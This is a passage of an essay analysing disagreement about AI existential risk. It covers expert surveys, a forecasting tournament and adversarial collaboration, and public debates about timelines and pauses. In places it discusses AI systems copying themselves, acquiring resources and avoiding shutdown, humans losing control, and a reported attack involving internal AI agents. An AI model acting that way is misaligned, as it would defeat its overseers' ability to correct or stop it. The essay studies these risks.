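Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the result did not depend on one loaded question. AI Impacts used four versions of the question, some of which made no assumption about future machines, and the median answer was 5% for three and 10% for the other. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. This answers much of Dietterich's objection but not van Erven's, because none of the versions specified a mechanism.

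Other critics doubt that the respondents represent the field. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for extra work from strangers. She suspects that junior researchers and people eager to be heard are more likely to reply. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, though a similar survey that Grace cites had a response rate of 4%. To avoid attracting only worried researchers, AI Impacts paid people to respond and described the subject in its invitation as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to take part, but those who did gave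 higher estimates of the risk, so underrepresenting them would make the overall result too low.

The remaining worry is that people who dismiss the danger, like Dietterich, refused to take part. Grace inferred from an informal poll that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks the real figure is lower. If it was 10%, all of them would have put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, then the true median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the actual responses. Grace says that answer was still 5% on one set of extinction questions. Many more of the non-respondents would have to be dismissive to change the result.

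Critics also point to the survey's funders, which include Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both fund work on AI risk and might welcome evidence that experts are worried. Grace says money for such surveys is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money, about $100,000, was paid to respondents to make the sample less biased. She has also written a long piece on the arguments against thinking that AI will cause extinction. Readers can judge the wording of the questions for themselves, but the funders could still have influenced which questions AI Impacts thought worth asking.

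Dietterich doubts that most respondents carefully analysed the risk before they gave a number, and he would rather fund careful analysis of it. This is his broadest criticism, and it would apply to any such survey. People unused to probabilities may also write 5% when they mean a chance too small to bother about, though this is less likely to explain the answers of the 38% or more who gave at least 10%. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but thinks they disprove the common reassurance that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey would disprove it even if the typical researcher's considered estimate were well below 5%.

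## What did forecasters and AI experts disagree about when they argued for eight weeks?

Dietterich wanted people to analyse the risk from AI carefully before they put a number on it. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to do roughly that. Half of them thought an AI catastrophe this century was very unlikely, and the other half were worried about one. They spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the two sides came to understand each other fairly well but hardly changed their views.

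### The 2022 tournament

The study grew out of a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Neither AI experts nor superforecasters persuaded the other group. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

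By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts had been almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in clean technology, the experts more so. The experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

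People with better short-term scores were neither more nor less worried about the long term. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The scores therefore don't show whom to believe about 2100, but they give some reason to doubt the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI advances, which was one of the things the two sides argued about in 2023.

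### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament results, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them. So the institute chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

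The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world's annual output below $1 trillion. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and working would not count, though Fenwick and Qureshi would call it an existential catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to such takeovers.

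The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

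Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to react, and three of the six said they lowered their estimates because of how governments and the public were responding. The debate therefore produced only part of this small convergence.

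One sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate of the risk from AI, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Someone who expects their estimate to rise should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten. They later raised it again, to one in a million.

At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. Small shifts are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about joint projects with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The forecasters had less evidence to work with than most such scholars, because no experiment they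 could run in eight weeks would show what AI will do in 2100.

The institute picked people because they disagreed, so its medians don't describe superforecasters or AI experts in general. In the tournament, the typical expert's estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the typical superforecaster's. In the eight-week debate, which used a slightly different question, the concerned group's initial estimate was 250 times the sceptics'.

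Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group. A funder of AI risk work might have hoped the sceptics would be persuaded, but they weren't, so the funding probably doesn't explain the main result. The selection of experts is a bigger problem, because it may have favoured people who worry about AI for the same reasons as Open Philanthropy's staff.

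### How the study measured a crux

Participants and staff proposed about 250 events that might change people's minds, nearly all with outcomes that would be known by 2030. The participants forecast 37 of them, spending about ten minutes on each of 33 and about an hour on each of the other four. For each event, they estimated the probability that it would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person must assign if the event didn't happen.

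The *value of information* is how much the answer to a question should move a person's estimate on average. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, has to be 25%. But the estimate moves by 18.8 points in the first case and 4.7 in the second, which is about 7.5 points on average with the same weights.

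Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale instead of percentage points, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often a bigger change of mind than going from 15% to 18%. If U is the catastrophe and C the event, then

value of information = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

where D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D measures how far the new estimate p is from the old estimate q, and is zero when they are equal.

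They compared the result with the most anyone could learn, which is an oracle's answer to whether the catastrophe will happen. The event in the example is worth about 5% of that maximum, which is typical of what the study found. For each person's own best question, the median value was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

A question's *value of discrimination* is how much its answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. It is negative if the answer should increase their disagreement. The best shared question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The table shows how two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, expected to react to the answer.

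| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the study combined into 22%. The expected gap between them after learning the answer is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale, the answer would be expected to reduce their disagreement by 5.35%. Blake and Yael were the median of the 121 possible pairs between the two groups, so the expected reduction would be smaller for about half the pairs.

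### What would change their minds?

The METR question would narrow the disagreement mainly if METR didn't find these abilities. After seven more years without them, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of METR finding them. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments and to want a demonstration. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a demonstration of a sort, but it doesn't settle the METR question, which also requires that an AI be able to replicate and avoid shutdown.

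Other questions mattered to only one side. The concerned group would learn a lot if at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, halved their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant's estimate would then drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore expected this question to widen the disagreement by about 10%. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether other superforecasters would become worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think people were treating a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new evidence.

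A theoretical solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accepted would lower the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. A fundraiser who announced such a breakthrough would therefore be addressing a concern that the sceptic didn't have.

Some popular topics did not matter to the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests before companies deploy AI systems. It also hardly mattered to them whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. A model solved a Millennium Prize problem in October 2026, so by their own forecasts, the typical sceptic should now be about as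 worried as before and the typical concerned participant slightly less worried.

Mathematics, though, helped to change Patel's mind. Participants may have misjudged what would change their minds, and the study itself contains evidence of this. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them later became less worried when officials began paying attention. Another question was about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected such disasters to raise their estimate to 37%. After an hour's thought about nearly the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the median if the disasters never happened.

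Eleven people per group is also very few for ranking 37 questions. When the researchers repeatedly redrew their samples at random, the concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking turned out to be noise.

### Where the two groups differed

The groups agreed that AI will become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Experts and superforecasters in the institute's 2026 panel gave similar dates for AGI, which also suggests that such people's disagreement isn't about its arrival. But the 2023 figures don't prove that the groups had the same timelines, since someone expecting powerful AI in 2035 and someone expecting it in 2095 could both say 90%.

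The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three sceptics said never. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, as happened with self-driving cars, and robots to improve more slowly than software. They also thought society might choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave that outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

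This disagreement is about urgency, which depends on when AI becomes dangerous. A sceptic who answered as James (a pseudonym) did, that the risk would look very different in the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, resembles the retired engineer who would leave her money to later generations. But the dates are a loose measure of danger, because some participants didn't think displacement had to be bad. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also asked whether "displace" would cover people who gradually merge with AI, or who follow AI advisers that really do represent their interests.

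Faster progress might not have brought the groups together. They also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptical group's was 2%. If that happened, ten participants would become more worried about a catastrophe by 2100, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Even Vincent and Stella, who were both in the concerned group, disagreed about what such growth would mean. Vincent would go up to 60%, and thought AI that could transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI that could end the world. Stella would go down to 1%, because the question counted only output under human control, and Stella thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful systems.

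Much of the remaining disagreement was about severity. Sceptics argued that an AI system could have any of a vast number of goals and that few would require wiping out humanity. One asked why a system wouldn't be just as likely to pursue pure mathematics. Concerned participants replied that people would be in the way of almost any ambitious goal.

Sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places. This explains some of the gap but not most of it. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was still 1% among sceptics and 32% in the other group.

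The estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The harms, whether from AI itself or its misuse, were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
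| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

At the end of the project, the concerned group's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Including a wider range of harms by 2100 reduces the ratio to less than 5, and extending the deadline to 3000 reduces it further, to 1.3. So the sceptics also thought AI could cause serious harm, but they expected it to come later and more often to stop short of extinction.

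The groups also differed on how well society would respond. Sceptics expected warning signs to appear and prompt regulation and better safeguards. Concerned participants expected companies and governments to race ahead because being cautious would mean losing money or power. Trust in society's response affects judgements of both severity and tractability, as does the belief that companies will solve alignment anyway.

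The study doesn't show how much the two groups disagreed about tractability, because it had no question about how far extra work would reduce the risk. Its questions about policy are a poor substitute. The median concerned participant put the risk at 18% if the United States adopted at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by the end of 2030, and at 28% if it didn't. But a government might pass such laws because it had started to take good advice in general, or because AI had become alarming. The ten-point difference therefore isn't an estimate of what the laws would achieve, let alone of what a donor could achieve by lobbying for them.

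Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while Teshi's own side did the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If each list has five independent items with a 50% chance each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second a 3% chance of survival. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the two sides disagree about what happens by default, and a new fact about AI models may do little to settle that.

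### Low estimates and support for the work

Nobody asked the participants whether they would donate to AI risk work, take a job in it or sign a statement. No organisation was asking them for money, so the study provides no evidence about how people judge an organisation's competence. The sceptics also shouldn't be counted as people who refuse support. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. The median sceptic put the chance of that disaster at 1%.

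A forecaster can also give a low number while knowing little about the risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and a decision-maker who hears only one of those figures may be misled. Many participants in the 2023 study stressed how speculative their estimates were. A sceptic who says 0.12% without evidence either way might want to fund METR's tests, whereas one who has found good evidence of safety has little reason to pay for more research.

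Even if we accept the estimates as given, whether they lead to different decisions depends on tractability. Suppose a well-run organisation could remove one hundred-thousandth of the risk for $1 million. With the concerned group's final median of 20%, the gift would cut the probability of catastrophe by 20 in 10 million, above the imaginary donors' threshold of 1 in 10 million. With the sceptics' 0.12%, it would cut the probability by 0.12 in 10 million, below the threshold. But if the organisation could remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, the sceptics' figure would rise to 1.2 in 10 million, and donors with either estimate would give.

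## What do public debaters about AI risk disagree about?

The Forecasting Research Institute paid its participants to find out why they disagreed, and they argued in private. Public debaters are trying to persuade an audience, so they may choose the argument that sounds best over the one that matters most to them. They also spend more time on what governments and companies should do, which bears more directly on what to support.

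We can sort a debater's claim by asking which judgement should change if the claim is false. The claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy is about urgency, because if the transformation comes sooner, the danger may be closer. Some claims fit two headings. The claim that engineers can make advanced AI obedient is about both severity and tractability, because if they can't, catastrophe is more likely and paying for more engineering looks less useful.

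### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto in June 2023 on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning and then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

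Bengio had long assumed that human-level AI was many decades away, but recent language models had led him to think it might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He and Tegmark feared that people would use such AI to do enormous harm, or that humanity would lose control of it.

LeCun accepted that machines would one day surpass people in every field, but he thought the language models of 2023 were a poor route there because they couldn't plan or understand the physical world. He expected engineers to give later systems fixed objectives and guardrails, and to make them safer gradually, as they had with jet engines. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Mitchell doubted that a system could be clever enough to outwit humanity yet fail to understand what people wanted from it. She thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

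Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won because the winner is the side that gains votes, but nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The totals don't show which argument changed people's minds or how many people switched sides, since switches in opposite directions cancel out. The motion gave no date or probability, so a person who put the risk at 1% could have voted either way.

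The debaters disagreed mostly about how severe the risk is and, to a lesser extent, how urgent it is. LeCun's doubts about language models have held up poorly, since the models' successors now complete long software projects and solve famous problems in mathematics. Nobody has yet tested the guardrails he proposes on a system that surpasses people in every field.

### Slow adoption and fast research

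The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because each stage of the process takes time. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and industries then reorganise around them.

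The hospital software company Epic built a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

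Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm, over preventing superintelligence. If AI spreads slowly, its dangers will appear in one industry at a time, and regulators will be able to respond. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules included circuit breakers that halt trading. Preventing superintelligence would require drastic limits on AI development before anyone had seen the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Its main harms, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies, and limits that left advanced AI to a few companies could add to them.

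Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because they expect most of the risk to come from deploying AI rather than developing it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a problem for this view, because OpenAI was using the agents involved only internally. They could count internal use as deployment, but a company can start using its own models at once, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would give little protection.

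The *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in the same month, depends on AI companies' internal use of AI. As Kokotajlo explained in a podcast debate with Narayanan, Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), the companies in the scenario automate coding, then all of AI research, and reach superintelligence in 2027, while the rest of the economy still looks much as it did in 2025. Narayanan also expected 2027 to look like 2025. Kokotajlo agreed that businesses were adopting AI slowly, and said adoption was about as fast as he had predicted.

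Kokotajlo thought superintelligent systems would take about a year, not 20, to automate the economy. He based this on how quickly American car factories switched to building aircraft in the Second World War, and supposed that systems better than the best people could make a similar switch in a third or a fifth of the time. He also expected the United States to cut regulations for fear of losing to China. Narayanan disagreed, expecting the changes to take decades and people's choices to do more to shape them.

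*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, disputes six claims. Three are about urgency: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress is strictly limited, and that people shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. The claim that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible fits both urgency and severity, since a system that can't exist will never arrive or hurt anyone. The claim that control is enough without alignment fits severity and tractability. The sixth, that "speculative" risks deserve lower priority, is about how much evidence a person needs before acting, so it fits none of the headings well.

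### What the two groups agreed on

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They still disagreed mainly about whether and when such AI would come, so urgency was the largest part of their disagreement.

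They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI will have at least as large an effect as the internet, and that it might still fail at some routine tasks in 2029. They wanted people to keep AI from running critical systems on its own, developers to disclose more, independent auditors to check those developers, and governments to get better at tracking the industry. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good.

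Narayanan and Kapoor even agreed that governments should guard against a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors without outside scrutiny. They doubted that one would happen, but the precaution would do little harm if they were right. A person can support all of these measures without deciding who is right about dates. Supporting the AI Futures Project's later proposal to delay superintelligence does require deciding, because the delay would give up years of benefits if the danger turned out to be small.

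The two outlooks remain incompatible despite agreement on policy. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, and hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead identify two things that any good outcome would need: arrangements that let people keep real control over their lives alongside AI, and enough international stability to build those arrangements. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could want both as much as someone who expects it next year.

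### Should AI companies pause now?

In the debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Kokotajlo faced Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, less than half of Kokotajlo's figure.

Erdil attributed most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the idea of a "software-only singularity". In this theory, AI systems find ways to do much more with a fixed supply of computing power and data, the resulting systems find further improvements, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects the weaknesses of today's models, such as their need for large amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

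The main policy they disputed was a pause, which Erdil thinks would come too early. This is partly a matter of timelines, since someone who expects full automation around 2040 has time to wait. The episode's subtitle, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", suggests that tractability is another reason, because a pause might achieve little until more people see why it is needed. The two men agreed about China and about the lack of an adequate plan, so distrust of those in power doesn't explain why only one of them wants to slow the companies down now.

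They also disagreed about how severe the risk is. Three consecutive chapters of the recording, about 20 minutes in all, cover how AI systems would treat people they far outnumber and outthink. Patel calls this another important crux, along with how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice. Someone who expects powerful AI to care about people could accept Kokotajlo's dates and still see no need for a pause.

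Kokotajlo also had to correct Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. He thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless they slow the companies down substantially. He sounds like a fatalist to someone who misses that condition, but he believes a slowdown would help.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about tractability, which is almost entirely what Scott Alexander and Irving dispute. Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, has argued against asking one company to pause by itself. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company stops research on new capabilities, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. Irving also doubts that it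 is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others pause too, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

The table sorts the main claims in the three debates. An asterisk marks a claim that fits a second heading.

| Side | Urgency | Tractability | Actor competence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Tegmark | Human-level AI may be only years away | – | – | People may misuse AI or lose control of it |
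| LeCun and Mitchell | Language models are a poor route to human-level AI | Engineers can build in guardrails* | – | Intelligence brings no wish to dominate |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will take decades to transform society | Resilience works, and drastic limits would backfire | Organisations can keep control of AI* | Superintelligence is an incoherent idea* |
| *AI 2027* | AI will soon automate AI research | A race with China will weaken regulation* | – | Alignment is unsolved* |
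| Erdil | An explosion before 2029 is unlikely | It is too early to pause* | Nobody has an adequate plan | AI is unlikely to kill everyone in the next few years* |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion before 2029 is more likely than not | Slowing the companies would help | Nobody has an adequate plan | Without a slowdown, people will probably lose control |

As in the surveys, public debaters rarely discuss the competence of the actors involved, and their few claims about it concern governments, companies and other users of AI rather than charities.

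### Granting the other side's premise

Debaters can test whether a claim is a crux by granting it and seeing what they still disagree about. Narayanan and Kokotajlo did this in 2025 when discussing superintelligence. Narayanan thought most tasks were more like writing than chess. More computing power makes a chess program far better than any person, but a writer is limited by knowledge of the world, disagreement about what good writing is, and how persuasive any text can be.

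Kokotajlo granted, for the sake of argument, that the best possible writing might be only slightly better than the best human writing. But he said an AI slightly better than the best people at every important task would still count as superintelligent. Narayanan took up that definition and asked why being slightly better would speed anything up dramatically, since people who improve a little at their jobs don't make the economy ten times larger.

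Kokotajlo answered that AI systems doing research would also think much faster than people. If they thought 30 times as fast and the company's supply of chips stayed the same, they would have a thirtieth as much computing power for each day's worth of thinking. If that shortage halved their productivity, research would still go 15 times as fast. Kokotajlo and his co-authors asked researchers at AI companies how much a shortage would slow them, combined the answers with another method, and estimated a speed-up of about 25 times.

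For other work, such as building rockets, he pointed to how much people vary. The best in the world may finish in a quarter of the time a typical professional needs. He argued that it would be a strange coincidence if the best person who happens to have lived were just short of the limit of what is possible.

The exchange didn't settle the matter, but it moved the argument from whether superintelligence makes sense to how much research depends on computing power, which companies can measure. Narayanan's comparison also helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. Checking a proof requires no experiments on people and no agreement about taste, so mathematics is closer to chess than to writing. One of the last topics in the 2026 debate was whether AI research is equally easy to check.

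In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to a sceptical reader named Jim, who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, so more reports like Jim's are unlikely to change Patel's mind. A stronger objection would be that the missing abilities will also hold back AI research.

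In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) accepts a moderate risk of existential catastrophe but still opposes a pause, arguing that never building superintelligence would be worse. The post compares AI progress to a flywheel that investment keeps turning, and warns that a pause would frighten investors and that restarting could be very hard. Better evidence of danger would change wolajacy's mind only if it showed that the risk was well above moderate. Evidence that the industry could restart after a pause might be more persuasive.

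### Stated reasons and real ones

Debaters may not state their real reasons for holding a position. When LeCun and Tegmark debated in 2023, LeCun worked for a company that stood to lose from restrictions on AI, and Tegmark led an institute that had called for a pause three months earlier. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, before joining Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo runs an organisation known for its warnings about AI. Both sides have interests like these, which are a reason to test their claims but don't refute them.

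One test of a stated reason is whether the person's position changes when that reason weakens. The first chapter of Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and his Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, roughly 15 years sooner, and he still thinks it is too early to pause. Perhaps his view never depended on the date, or perhaps 2040 is still far enough away for him to wait. To find out, one could ask him whether he would support a pause if he thought there was a 60% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

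Narayanan and Kapoor's position is harder to test, because they describe their essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they could give up several of its arguments and keep the rest. Still, their forecast seems to be the real reason for their policy views, rather than one chosen to justify a dislike of heavy regulation. When they considered a world in which the forecast was wrong, they agreed that governments should guard against a secret intelligence explosion. Someone who simply disliked heavy regulation would have had little reason to agree to this. Similarly, Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, which fits badly with the suspicion that they are hostile to AI itself.
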